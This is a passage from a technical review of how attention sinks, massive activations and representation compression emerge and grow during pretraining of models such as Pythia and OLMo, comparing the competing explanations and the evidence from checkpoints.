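These losses are small in absolute terms because the finished models complete only about 4% to 5% of the artificial pairs correctly. A loss of 3.1 points therefore removes most of a model's accuracy on this task, and a loss of 10 points is no longer possible. The low baseline also makes the results sensitive to random variation, and removing a single set of random heads could shift them by several points. Xu used four to eight such sets as controls, and the OLMoE head stood out clearly from them, but the former Pythia induction heads did not.

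A head's label also depends on the text. Li found that induction heads in GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Llama-3-8B behave like sinks on ordinary text and switch to induction when a sequence repeats. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a similar switch, where a head contributes on some tokens and otherwise attends to the first token. Xu's test inputs contain a repeated token that should trigger induction, so a former induction head that still attends to the first token on these inputs has lost its earlier role. Testing on these inputs may also understate how many heads act as sinks on ordinary text.

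The clearest challenge to the idea that heads stay sinks comes from OLMo 2 7B, a newer model. In *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked its heads across 109 checkpoints, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They call a head dormant if the average length of its output falls below a chosen fraction of its layer's average. Fewer than 0.1% of heads were dormant before 5 billion tokens. The share peaked at around 55 billion tokens, then generally declined to 16.5% by the end of the first training stage. Some dormant heads became active again. For example, head 13 in layer 15 became dormant early on but was active by about 2,000 billion tokens.

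This doesn't necessarily contradict Xu, because a head can have a sink without being dormant. A head with a sink has a small output only if the sink token's value vector is short. If that vector grows, or if the other heads in the layer weaken, the head can stop counting as dormant without changing where it attends. OLMo 2 7B also divides its attention between the first token and a later one, so a test based only on the first token would miss part of its sink behaviour. Deciding whether head 13 gave up its sink would require measuring its attention at the same checkpoints.

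The dates don't apply directly to OLMo 1B either. The developers changed the type of normalisation for OLMo 2 after stability problems with the earlier models (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). Most of the 109 checkpoints are about 40 billion tokens apart, so dormant heads could have multiplied at any point between 5 and 55 billion tokens.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that the learning-rate schedule has little to do with dormant heads. This may be true of the later decline, but the learning rate stopped rising after 2,000 steps, within the interval in which dormant heads first became common, so these checkpoints can't rule out a connection. At this model's batch size, 2,000 steps is about 8 billion tokens. The paper gives 17 billion, which is also within that interval. The frequent early checkpoints described in Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints* could narrow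 the interval for the smaller OLMo 2 model.

### Outliers in OLMo 7B

The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo models, has also examined how their weights and activations change during training. In *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, Merrill (2024) studied why training runs sometimes became unstable. He passed 500 documents from the Pile, each cut to at most 2,048 tokens, through checkpoints of the July 2024 version of OLMo 7B.

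Merrill used two measures of how far the largest values stand out. One, which he calls max-sparsity, is the same maximum-to-median ratio that Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tracked in Pythia. The other, for a vector with n entries, is:

```
norm-sparsity = √n × (square root of the sum of squares) / (sum of magnitudes)
```

Norm-sparsity equals 1 if all entries have the same magnitude and rises as a few come to dominate. For example, a vector with 99 entries of 1 and one entry of 100 has a max-sparsity of 100 and a norm-sparsity of about 5. Max-sparsity depends only on the largest value and the median, while norm-sparsity depends on every entry.

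Overall, the weights shrank throughout training, and so did the activations in every layer but the last, where they levelled off. But a few values grew far larger than the rest. By both measures, these outliers emerged early and were most pronounced in the lowest layers. In the output of the embedding table, ten activations ended up outside the range seen at initialisation. Past layer 12, each layer had at most one such activation, and usually none.

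The ratio of the largest to the median weight rose during training, but the weights' norm-sparsity fell at first and began to rise only after step 40,000. Merrill suggests that training initially shrank many of the weights that had started out large. If so, the largest weights could grow relative to the median while the weights as a whole became more uniform in size.

The concentration of OLMo's outliers in the lowest layers seems to conflict with Pythia, where the ratio of the largest to the median activation is highest in the middle layers. The two results probably concern different kinds of outlier. OLMo's embedding table gives a token the same vector wherever it occurs, so an unusually large value there can't be specific to the first position. Merrill compares the outliers in OLMo to Dettmers and colleagues' outlier features, which affect many tokens. Any average over the positions in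 a 2,048-token document would largely hide a massive activation on the first token.

The falling activation norms have the same limitation. The typical token's vector could shrink while the first token's vector grew, and a measurement dominated by the other 2,047 tokens would show a decline. Merrill did not report the first token separately, and Xu measured attention rather than vector lengths. Their results therefore show when sinks and outliers in general emerge in OLMo, but not when massive activations or compression do.

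## Does representation compression over training follow the same course?

Compression does not follow the same course. Researchers use the word for two measurements that change differently during training. The compression valley, measured on all the tokens of one text, mostly deepens as training continues. The number of directions a model uses across thousands of texts typically falls at the very start, then grows, then shrinks again. This late shrinkage is not just the valley measured another way, because the first token, with its unusually large activations, produces most of the valley, and the main study of the second measurement never includes that token.

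### Two measurements with one name

A compression valley is a difference between the layers of one checkpoint, measured on a single text. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports that entropy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is typically high at the first layer, drops sharply, and then climbs to a peak around layer 27.

Researchers usually follow compression over training by taking one vector from each of many texts at a fixed layer and comparing checkpoints. A low value then means that the model represents different texts in similar ways, whereas in a valley it means that one direction dominates within a single text.

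| | Compression valley | Dimension over training |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors in the matrix | Every token of one text | Usually the last token of each of many texts |
| First token | Included | Usually left out |
| Average vector subtracted | Usually not | Yes |
| What is compared | Layers | Checkpoints |

The choice of vectors also affects how compression appears to vary across layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effective rank of representations in eight fully trained Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models, averaged over 16 million tokens. It rises through the early layers, peaks, and then changes little at depths where the entropy of a single text's representations is often lowest.

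### How the valley changes during training

Skean and colleagues measured the entropy of single texts at every layer of Pythia-410M, at checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000. Entropy fell steadily in the middle layers as training progressed, but changed very little in the earliest layers after the initial phase. This fits the joint onset near step 1,000, followed by a long period in which the first token's vector stays larger than the others.

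They also measured entropy at several points inside each layer. The raw outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks were often only mildly compressed, and entropy dropped markedly once those outputs were added to the residual stream. A massive activation would produce this pattern, because it stays in the stream while later blocks add little to it.

The valley's position can depend on the input. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) tested Pythia checkpoints on prompts of 512 random tokens. Early in training, entropy was flat across the layers. As training continued, the model compressed these prompts more and more near the final layers rather than in the middle.

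### Effective rank and spectral decay

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* gives the most detailed account of the second kind of compression. Li, Agrawal and colleagues studied checkpoints of Pythia models from 160M to 12B parameters and of two OLMo 2 models. They ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through each checkpoint and kept one vector per text, the last layer's output for the last token. The model predicts the next token directly from this vector, which can contain information from the whole text.

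They then centred the data, which means subtracting the average vector from every row, and calculated the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one direction. Two measures summarise them. RankMe is the effective rank of the centred data, with the eigenvalues in place of the squared singular values. The spectral decay α, which they call α-ReQ, describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink from the largest to the smallest. If λ_i is the i-th largest, then:

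```
λ_i ∝ i^(−α)
```

For a model with 1,024 channels whose eigenvalues follow the power law exactly, the two correspond as follows:

| Spectral decay α | Share of the largest direction | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | about 800 |
| 1 | 13% | about 180 |
| 2 | 61% | about 5 |

Compression therefore lowers the effective rank and raises α. The effective rank can't exceed the number of channels, so it tends to be higher in wider models, whereas α doesn't depend on width.

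### Three phases of training

Li, Agrawal and colleagues found the same three phases in both families. The effective rank collapses during a short "warmup" phase, then grows by a factor of two to three in the "entropy-seeking" phase. It falls again in the "compression-seeking" phase, as variation concentrates along the directions that are already strongest. The training loss falls almost steadily throughout and does not reflect these reversals.

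The paper plots the phases without listing the steps at which they change, but it links the initial collapse to warmup, the period when the learning rate rises. Warmup ends at step 1,430 in Pythia (3 billion tokens) and step 2,000 in OLMo 2 7B (about 8 billion). At step 1,000, OLMo 2 7B was still in warmup and produced repetitive text with little connection to the prompt. The boundary between expansion and compression comes much later and has no exact step. The sequence may also continue beyond three phases, because OLMo 2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression late in its run.

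The pattern held for different numbers of texts, text lengths and datasets. It appeared in the intermediate layers as well as the layer that feeds the output head.

To see what could cause the phases, the researchers trained a toy model with one linear layer that produces features and another that turns them into scores for each class. Each class stands in for a vocabulary entry. All three phases appeared when some classes were more frequent than others and the features had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Language models meet both conditions, with tens of thousands of unevenly frequent vocabulary entries and at most a few thousand feature dimensions.

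In the toy model, the frequent classes separate first. Their directions then grow, which raises the effective rank. The rare classes separate last, when no unused directions remain, so the model encodes them along existing ones. Strong directions also grow faster than weak ones, because each grows at a rate proportional to its size. The effective rank therefore falls. This final compression disappeared when all classes were equally frequent, or when the features had nearly as many dimensions as there were classes.

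The toy model has no attention and no first token, so compression over training can arise without massive activations or sinks. However, the model is too simple to prove that this happens in a transformer.

### The link to memorisation and generalisation

Li, Agrawal and colleagues connect the expansion to memorising short phrases and the later compression to using longer context. They measured memorisation by comparing Pythia's predictions with those of an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs in the training data and counts what came next. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, about 89% of the matches were five tokens or shorter, so the correlation between the two models' predictions mostly reflects short phrases.

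This correlation rose during the expansion, peaked towards its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply at about the time the correlation levelled off, so most of the improvement came during the compression-seeking phase. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both phases.

The evidence for a causal link is weak. Across the checkpoints of the five Pythia models from 1B to 12B, SciQ accuracy correlated with effective rank at −0.64 to −0.89. But any two quantities that drift over training will be correlated, and SciQ accuracy also rose while effective rank was growing. The researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational.

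The dominant directions don't hold most of the useful information. In one experiment, keeping only the ten strongest directions of Pythia-1B's representations cut its SciQ accuracy from 83.8% to 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Removing only those ten gave 84.9%. Variation moves into a few directions during the compression-seeking phase, but the model still relies on the many weak ones.

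*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) also argues for caution. It reports the effective rank of the output heads of 108 small models, which were trained for the study and varied in size, amount of data and training settings. The effective rank helped to predict performance but did not determine it. Because the effective rank of an output head is a property of the weights rather than of the representations, this is an indirect test of the phases.

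Studies also disagree about whether the layers at the bottom of the entropy valley give the best representations for tasks such as classification. Skean and colleagues associated low entropy with the best layers for these tasks. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that near the bottom of the valley, representations still depended heavily on which words a text used and separated meanings poorly. Representations separated them cleanly only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the best layers for such tasks at 25% to 75% of the network's depth, a range wide enough to include both the bottom of the valley and part of the later rise in entropy.

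### Other evidence on the phases

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) also found a late fall in dimension in *The Shape of Learning*, using a very different method. They estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each token vector and its two nearest neighbours. In a space with many dimensions, the second neighbour is rarely much further away than the first. If the data have d dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/d), which is 2 for one dimension and about 1.07 for ten.

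They applied this to checkpoints of four BLOOM models, Pythia-2.8B and TinyLlama-1.1B. Averaged over the layers, intrinsic dimension rose sharply early in training and later declined. Two other estimators gave similar results. There was no initial collapse, and the timing of the rise and fall didn't follow the learning-rate warm-up, which lasted 375 million tokens in BLOOM, 3 billion in Pythia and 4 billion in TinyLlama. Li, Agrawal and colleagues tie only the collapse to the warm-up, so this doesn't contradict them, but it suggests that the later phases have some other cause.

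Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, applied the method of Li, Agrawal and colleagues to a new 254-million-parameter model trained on about 100 billion tokens. Effective rank again rose and then fell, at different times in different layers. They also trained a version that first learned to produce formal logical proofs. This version compressed more than the ordinary model in the later phase and averaged 87.4% accuracy on 17 language tasks, against 77.3% for the ordinary model. Greater compression again accompanied better performance, but training on proofs could have increased both independently, and each result comes from a single long run.

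The early phases may not be specific to language. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a randomly initialised model was trained on time series rather than text, and its effective rank collapsed in nearly all 28 layers and then expanded. A model that had already learned language started from a compressed state, and its middle layers gained rank while its early and late layers lost it.

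In contrast, *NITP* (2026) reports that under ordinary next-token training, the effective rank of the last layer fell quickly and continuously, then settled at a low value, with no expansion. The data were centred, but the matrix contained every token in a training batch instead of the last token of each text. That difference could explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested this.

### Removing the first token or centring the data

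Since studies choose different tokens and only some centre the data, we need to know how much each choice can change the result. Consider an invented text of 100 tokens. The first token's vector has length 1,000. Each of the other 99 has length 10, made up of a part of length 8 that they all share and a part of length 6 that is unique to the token. All these parts are perpendicular to one another and to the first token. The results are:

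| Tokens included | Centred | Share of top direction | Entropy (nats) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | No | 99.0% | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| All 100 | Yes | 99.6% | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Without the first | No | 64% | 2.29 | 9.8 |
| Without the first | Yes | 1.0% | 4.58 | 98 |

Centring alone doesn't remove the effect of the first token, and in this example it slightly lowers the entropy. The average vector contains 1,000/100 = 10 units along the first token's direction. Subtracting it leaves the first token with 990 of its 1,000 units and gives every other token −10 units along the same direction. Centring does remove the part that the ordinary tokens share, so the full variety among them is visible only after both steps.

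Razzhigaev and colleagues also measured anisotropy, the share of variation along the top direction, in centred batches of at least 4,096 token vectors. It was highest in the middle layers and grew during training before stabilising. They don't mention excluding first tokens. With the lengths from the example, two first tokens pointing the same way in a batch of 4,096 would give the top direction at least 83% of the variation. The growth in anisotropy could therefore largely reflect massive activations. Their measure of intrinsic dimension is much less affected because it counts every vector equally, regardless of length.

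Removing position 0 may not be enough either. The sink isn't always the first token, so McClendon and colleagues locate it in each model by its large activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* found an average of about 6.7 sink tokens besides the first in Pythia-410M and a 1-billion-parameter Qwen model. Over 40% were full stops, commas or line breaks. Removing the directions associated with these tokens reduced the largest eigenvalue by about 19%, so they also contribute to the dominant direction.

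### Are the two kinds of compression related?

No study appears to have calculated entropy on the same training checkpoints both with and without the first token. Song, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. They discarded the first few tokens of each document and any others whose vectors were far longer than the document's median, then centred the rest within each document, as in the last row of the table above. They measured dimension with the participation ratio.

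In eight finished models from five families, the deep valley disappeared. The dimension rose slightly in the early layers and then declined gradually, with a typical value of about 117 in the later half of the network. By contrast, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues included the first token and measured an entropy of 0.02 bits in LLaMA3-8B, which corresponds to barely more than one direction. Ordinary tokens therefore keep varying in many directions even while the representation of the whole text appears to collapse.

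Song and colleagues also applied their method to 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. The dimension first fell and then rose, which resembles the initial collapse and expansion that Li, Agrawal and colleagues found across texts. So a similar collapse and expansion also occur among the ordinary tokens of a document, and an oversized token in the matrix can't be the cause.

Pythia-1.4B's representations went through one large change between steps 256 and 512 (0.5 to 1.1 billion tokens). Song and colleagues measured the dimension of each document's representation at each layer and the distance between its average vector and those of other documents. Almost none of the later-layer results were in the range typical of finished models at step 256, but the vast majority were at step 512. In other Pythia models, attention sinks probably first appear between steps 512 and 1,000. If the same is true of Pythia-1.4B,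 the representations of its ordinary tokens reorganised before the sinks formed. Massive activations could still have come first, because their onset is known only to fall between steps 1 and 1,000.

Leaving the first token out of a matrix doesn't remove its influence on the model, because later tokens still attend to it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that sinks keep token vectors distinct by limiting how much the attention heads mix them. If so, a massive activation could lower the entropy of a whole text while helping to keep the entropy of its ordinary tokens high. Testing this would require removing the massive activation from the model at successive checkpoints, then measuring the entropy of only the remaining tokens.

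## Why does training make them grow?

None of the proposed explanations for this growth covers all three phenomena. The best-supported explanation for attention sinks is that a head often has nothing useful to add, and attending to the first token lets it add almost nothing. Gradient descent then reinforces the pattern, because attention to that token shrinks its value vector, which makes the token an even better target. The growth of massive activations also depends on the optimiser, which can turn tiny gradients into steady updates. Compression follows from the length of the first token's vector, so it needs no separate explanation. The explanations differ on whether sinks or massive activations should come first, and published checkpoint measurements don't yet settle the question.

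### A small task that produces sinks

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, by Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), reproduces the growth in an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence opens with a start symbol, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. Most characters are followed by one drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and are estimated from Shakespeare. The exceptions are three trigger characters, "t", "e" and the space. The character after a trigger copies the one before the trigger, so "a" then "t" is followed by another "a".

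A transformer with one layer and one head solved this by learning the character probabilities in its feed-forward block and copying with its head. Removing the head's output made predictions after a trigger worse than guessing but left the other predictions unchanged. On a trigger, the head attended to the previous character. On any other character, there was nothing to copy, and the head attended to the start symbol.

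Both kinds of error fell almost to zero within 1,000 steps. Attention to the start symbol began to rise as the copying error fell, and it kept rising long after both errors were near zero, while the symbol's value vector kept shrinking.

### Mutual reinforcement

Guo and colleagues explain this continued growth with a simplified version of the model. They assume that the feed-forward block already predicts perfectly after an ordinary character v. The model's scores for the next character are then:

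```
scores = log p_v + (e^α × β + c) / (e^α + M)
```

Here p_v holds the correct probabilities, α is the head's attention score for the start symbol, and β is that symbol's value vector. M is the number of other tokens, whose attention scores are all zero, and c is the sum of their value vectors. The correct answer is log p_v alone, so the fraction is interference. (It does no harm if it adds the same amount to every score, because softmax ignores such a shift.)

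If β is small, raising α reduces the interference, because e^α also appears in the denominator. Gradient descent therefore moves attention to the start symbol. Once α is large, the fraction is close to β, so most of the remaining interference comes from the start symbol's value vector. Gradient descent then shrinks the parts of β that change the prediction. Attention to the start symbol now interferes less, so increasing α again reduces the error. Guo and colleagues call this loop mutual reinforcement.

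The loop slows down as it proceeds. With β held constant, the gradient on α falls in proportion to e^(−2α), which gives logarithmic growth:

```
dα/dt ∝ e^(−2α)   →   e^(2α) ∝ t   →   α ≈ ½ ln t
```

Training 100 times as long therefore adds only about 2.3 to the score, but cuts the attention left for other tokens roughly tenfold. With α held at a large constant value, the entries of β settle at nearly equal values. If β starts out random, its length falls to about 1/√64, or one eighth, of its initial value.

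In the trained one-layer model, the score rose roughly logarithmically between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then faster, before levelling off around step 100,000. The value vector shrank throughout. With ReLU attention instead of softmax, the weights needn't sum to one, so the head could output zero. The model still learned the task, but no sink formed and the value vector did not shrink.

The proofs treat each half of the loop separately, with the other half held fixed. When α and β can both change, the theorem only identifies states where training could settle, and some of these have no sink. In the simplified model, c is the same in every sequence, so β can learn to cancel it even when α is small. The evidence that trained models nevertheless end up with large α is experimental.

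The task also doesn't explain why position 0 is special. When Guo and colleagues removed the start symbol, the first character did not become a sink, and triggers and delimiters seemed to serve as sinks instead. In OLMo 7B, which has no start symbol, the first token remained a sink even after they shuffled the words of the prompt.

### Why the optimiser matters

One- and two-layer models trained on Bigram-Backcopy had sinks but no unusually long start-symbol vector. In three-layer models, the vector became long, and its length grew linearly under Adam, the optimiser used for most language models. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent removed the long vector but not the sinks.

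Guo and colleagues suggest a reason based on normalisation. Lengthening the vector along the direction that attracts attention improves its alignment, but each further increase helps less. In their simplified model, the gradient on the length m is at most of this order:

```
log t / (√t × m³)
```

Plain gradient descent would then make m grow no faster than about t^(1/8), ignoring the logarithm, so doubling m would take at least 256 times as much training. Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so a tiny gradient that keeps pointing the same way still produces a nearly constant step, and m grows about linearly. The paper presents this as a potential mechanism and supports it with a simulation of m alone.

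McClendon and colleagues found support for this role of Adam in Pythia-410M. They compared the training loss's upward push on the weights that write the sink token's largest channels with the downward pull of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Before Adam's rescaling, the push was about 0.0001, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01. After rescaling, it exceeded the decay for the large channels but stayed near zero for randomly chosen channels.

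Weight decay also limits the growth. In their own 51-million-parameter model, McClendon and colleagues found that the norm w of these weights grew with the square root of training time, more slowly than linearly. They infer that the push weakens in proportion to 1/w. If c is the strength of the push, λ the decay coefficient, and time counts the accumulated learning rate, then:

```
dw/dt = c/w − λw
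w² = (c/λ) × (1 − e^(−2λt))     starting from w = 0
```

Early on, w is about √(2ct). Later it approaches √(c/λ), so quadrupling the weight decay halves the maximum. The paper's runs with different decay settings roughly followed this relationship.

This balance explains the rise and the peak but not the later decline. At the usual decay setting, the massive activation shrank even though the norm of the weights kept rising, from 10.8 to 11.5, because each unit of weight norm produced less activation. McClendon and colleagues did not find out why.

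### The test on OLMo 7B

To see whether the same dynamics occur in a real model, Guo and colleagues examined checkpoints of the April 2024 version of OLMo 7B, taken every 500 steps up to step 10,000, then at steps 25,000 and 50,000, and then every 50,000 steps up to 449,000. At each checkpoint, they fed the model "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and measured layer 24. Both the first token and the first full stop became sinks.

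Attention to these two tokens rose quickly and then stayed between 90% and 100%. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the first token's lead in attention score grew roughly logarithmically while the sink tokens' value vectors shrank. The first token's vector lengthened linearly throughout training. The table shows how Guo and colleagues judge the match.

| Prediction | Theory | Trained toy models | OLMo 7B |
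|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in attention score grows logarithmically | Yes | Yes | Inconclusive |
| Value vector shrinks steadily | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First token's vector lengthens linearly | Inconclusive | Yes | Yes |
| All ordinary tokens give the sink nearly the same score | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They found similar trends with 128 Wikipedia extracts of eight tokens each. The start of the rise is hard to interpret with such short inputs, because an untrained head already gives the first of eight tokens about a third of its attention. The value vectors are better evidence, since short inputs don't make them shrink. Gu and colleagues also found that the first token's keys are small in trained models, so the sink depends on the angle between keys and queries rather than on the keys' length.

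In OLMo 7B, attention scores and value vectors change together, as we would expect if they reinforced each other. The researchers only observed this model and did not retrain it, so their results don't show that either change causes the other. Growth also isn't always linear. In Pythia-410M, McClendon and colleagues found that the sink token's overall size peaked and then declined.

### Massive activations as a response to sinks

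Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that sinks cause massive activations during training. Their account starts from backpropagation, which computes how each part of the network should change. The gradient on a token's value vector is a sum over all the tokens that attend to it:

```
gradient on v_s = sum over t ≥ s of  A[t, s] × g_t
```

Here A[t, s] is the attention from token t to token s, and g_t is the gradient on token t's head output. If 1,000 later tokens each give the first token half their attention, it receives 500 tokens' worth of gradient, while the average token receives one. Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. In their small models and in finished models such as Qwen3-8B, the gradient reaching the first token at the attention block's input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. At successive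 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, the excess was largest in the value gradients, smaller in the key gradients and absent from the query gradients.

Normalisation can damp this gradient on its way back to the residual stream, because the most it can pass back is inversely proportional to the length of the vector it normalises. Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations grow to regulate the gradient pressure that sinks create. Their main evidence is that when they weakened the gradients on the value path, the massive activations shrank but the sinks remained.

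Their theorem gives a vector length that is sufficient to keep the gradient below a chosen limit. As McClendon and colleagues point out, the theorem includes no penalty for exceeding that length, so it can't predict the peak or the decline. The argument is also incomplete. Gradient descent reduces the loss, not the size of gradients, so the damping effect of a long vector doesn't by itself explain why training lengthens the vector.

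The damping also doesn't depend on any one massive value. When McClendon and colleagues removed large channels one at a time, the product of the gradient and the length of the token's vector stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the largest channel changed that length by only about 5%. Gradient pressure might therefore explain why the vector becomes long, but not why a few channels come to hold nearly all of its length.

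*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports that in its ordinary Pythia-410M model, value gradients on the first token grew in the same middle to late layers as the sink. This fits Chen and colleagues' account but doesn't show whether the massive activation came afterwards.

### The variance account

Li and colleagues propose the opposite order, in which massive activations produce sinks. They fed random sequences to Llama-2-7B and measured how much each channel varied between sequences. This variance was highest at the first token right after layer 1's attention heads had averaged the value vectors, and it fell sharply at later positions, where each output is an average of several vectors.

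The matrix that combines the heads' outputs preserves the difference because it tends to give larger weights to the dimensions in which the first token varies most. A few hidden units with unusually large weights, which the paper calls super neurons, then turn this difference into the massive activation that produces the sink.

This account also explains why every token in a run of identical tokens can develop a massive activation, since averaging identical vectors doesn't reduce their variance.

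Li and colleagues describe a chain that runs from layer to layer in a trained model. If training built the chain in the same order, super neurons would grow first, then massive activations, then sinks. They did not test this across checkpoints. They pretrained 152-million-parameter models with altered attention, but those results are evidence about whether the variance difference matters, not about which part of the chain develops first.

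The variance difference can't determine the timing on its own, because it exists before training. An untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly, so when it averages ten independent value vectors, the result has about a tenth of the variance of a single vector. Yet Pythia 1B has no sink heads at step 512. The difference may explain which token becomes the sink, but when the sink forms would depend on when the super neurons grow.

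### A proof that some tasks require a sink

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) asks whether a model could do without sinks. The paper analyses a task in which each sequence has a start symbol, one trigger at a random position, and ordinary tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the start symbol. Everywhere else it must output zero.

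The proof makes several assumptions:

- The model consists only of softmax attention, with no feed-forward blocks.
- Built-in markers identify the start symbol, the trigger and the ordinary tokens.
- The start symbol has no content of its own, and the other tokens' content comes from a continuous distribution with bounded density.
- The error is the largest one over all possible inputs and positions, not the average.

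The theorem applies to one-layer models. If this error is small enough, then with probability arbitrarily close to one, the head must give nearly all its attention to the start symbol at every non-trigger position.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the head gives a noticeable share of its attention to ordinary tokens when its output should be zero. Ran-Milo uses short sequences to show that each such token's contribution must then be almost zero by itself, so the value matrix must map many ordinary tokens almost to zero. Two of those tokens can differ clearly in content, which means the correct averages at the trigger differ too, but the model has erased the difference and can't get both right.

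In Guo and colleagues' simplified model, the start symbol's value vector could cancel a constant contribution from the other tokens. Here that contribution varies with the content of each sequence, so no fixed vector can cancel it.

For deeper models, the theorem is weaker and guarantees a sink in at least one layer, at one or more non-trigger positions. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head indeed had no sink while others did. Ran-Milo also constructs a ReLU attention model that solves the task exactly with no attention on the start symbol. Experiments in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) suggest that sinks can form without a requirement to output exactly zero. They formed when the head only had to reduce its output on certain tokens, and they were stronger when the reduction was greater.

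Proving that a task requires a sink doesn't establish when the sink forms. The theorem applies to every model with low enough error, regardless of how it was trained, and doesn't involve training steps or a learning rate. It implies only that a model can't master the task without a sink, which could form much earlier for some other reason. The theorem also doesn't quantify "low enough", so we can't use it to identify a checkpoint by which a real model must have a sink. Ran-Milo leaves the question of where sinks emerge to a future analysis of training.

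*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* found that sinks still formed when the training data contained few cases where a head needed to do nothing, but they formed more slowly.

### Over-mixing

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that attention sinks help keep token representations distinct across the network's layers. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing over many layers can make their representations nearly identical. A head that attends to the first token, whose value vector is small, mixes the other tokens less.

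They derive an upper limit on how much changing one input token can alter another token's final vector. The limit adds up all the paths by which information can travel between the two tokens, and each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it. Suppose every head moves 80% of its attention to the first token and keeps the rest in the same proportions. A path through three attention layers between ordinary tokens then has 0.2³, or 0.8%, of its former weight. This lowers the limit, but the actual influence may already have been well below it.

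If sinks protect against over-mixing, they should be more common in deeper models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues found more sinks in the larger Llama 3.1 models, and almost none in small models trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. They also describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start symbol. That head fits the do-nothing account equally well, since a head that adds nothing to a token's representation also avoids mixing. Even if limiting the mixing is useful, that doesn't explain how gradient descent produces sinks during training.

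### Checkpoint observations that could separate the accounts

The accounts imply different sequences of events, most of which researchers could check with public weights.

| Account | Expected order in training | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual reinforcement | A head learns a useful role, then its sink grows as the sink's value vector shrinks | Sinks that deepen while the value vector stays large |
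| Gradient pressure | Sinks, then concentrated gradients, then massive activations | Massive activations before any sinks |
| Variance difference | Super neurons, then massive activations, then sinks | Sinks before any super neurons or massive activations |
| Over-mixing | Tokens influence one another more and more, until sinks form and reduce it | Sinks that form while this influence is still weak |

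The necessity theorem isn't in the table because it makes no prediction about order.

The length of the first token's vector in Pythia 1B at step 512, when the model has no sink heads, would help decide between gradient pressure and the variance account. A long vector would be evidence against gradient pressure as its cause. A short one would leave both accounts possible, because Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. OLMo 1B is more promising because it has many public checkpoints between 52 and 117 billion tokens, when its first sinks appear.

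To test the mutual reinforcement explanation, researchers need to measure attention and value vectors in the same head at each checkpoint. The induction heads in Pythia 1B that later became sinks fit the order this explanation predicts, but they are only a few of the model's 74 sink heads. To test the over-mixing explanation, researchers could change one input token at successive checkpoints and measure how much the other tokens' vectors change.

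Xu argues that a theory of sinks must also explain why the lowest two layers never developed any in the three models he studied. He suggests that a head can only usefully do nothing once at least two earlier layers have mixed the tokens. But Guo and colleagues found many sink heads in layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B, using a prompt that began with the start symbol. The start symbol has its own embedding, so a head can recognise it without help from earlier layers, whereas it can't recognise an ordinary first token until the early layers have changed that token's vector. The lack of sinks in the lowest layers of Xu's models may therefore reflect how heads identify the first token rather than a general limit on where sinks can form.

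## What changes when a model is retrained under different conditions?

Researchers can delay attention sinks, move them to another token or almost eliminate them by changing how they train a model. They can also shrink the largest activation by a factor of 40 while keeping most of the sinks. In these experiments, sinks depend mainly on whether an attention head has another way to add nothing to the residual stream, while massive activations depend mainly on normalisation, weight decay and the optimiser. The two usually appear together in standard pre-norm models, but other designs can have one without the other.

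### Why retrain a model?

Researchers can test whether one feature depends on another by changing one condition before training starts and letting the whole network adapt to it. If attention sinks still form in a model that never develops massive activations, then sinks don't require them. Checkpoints from a single training run are harder to interpret when several features emerge together. In Pythia, sinks, induction heads and previous-token heads all develop at about the same time, and we can't tell from the weights which of them would have appeared without the others. Editing a finished model has a different weakness, because the rest of the network has already adapted to whatever the edit removes.

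Full training runs are expensive, so most comparisons use one run per setting, and chance can greatly affect the results. Three similar 1-billion-parameter runs by Peng and colleagues ended with sink rates from 33% to 68%. A drop from 46% to 42% may therefore be due to chance, but a drop from 46% to 4% probably isn't. Changing a setting can also make the model learn less well, which could itself affect the sinks.

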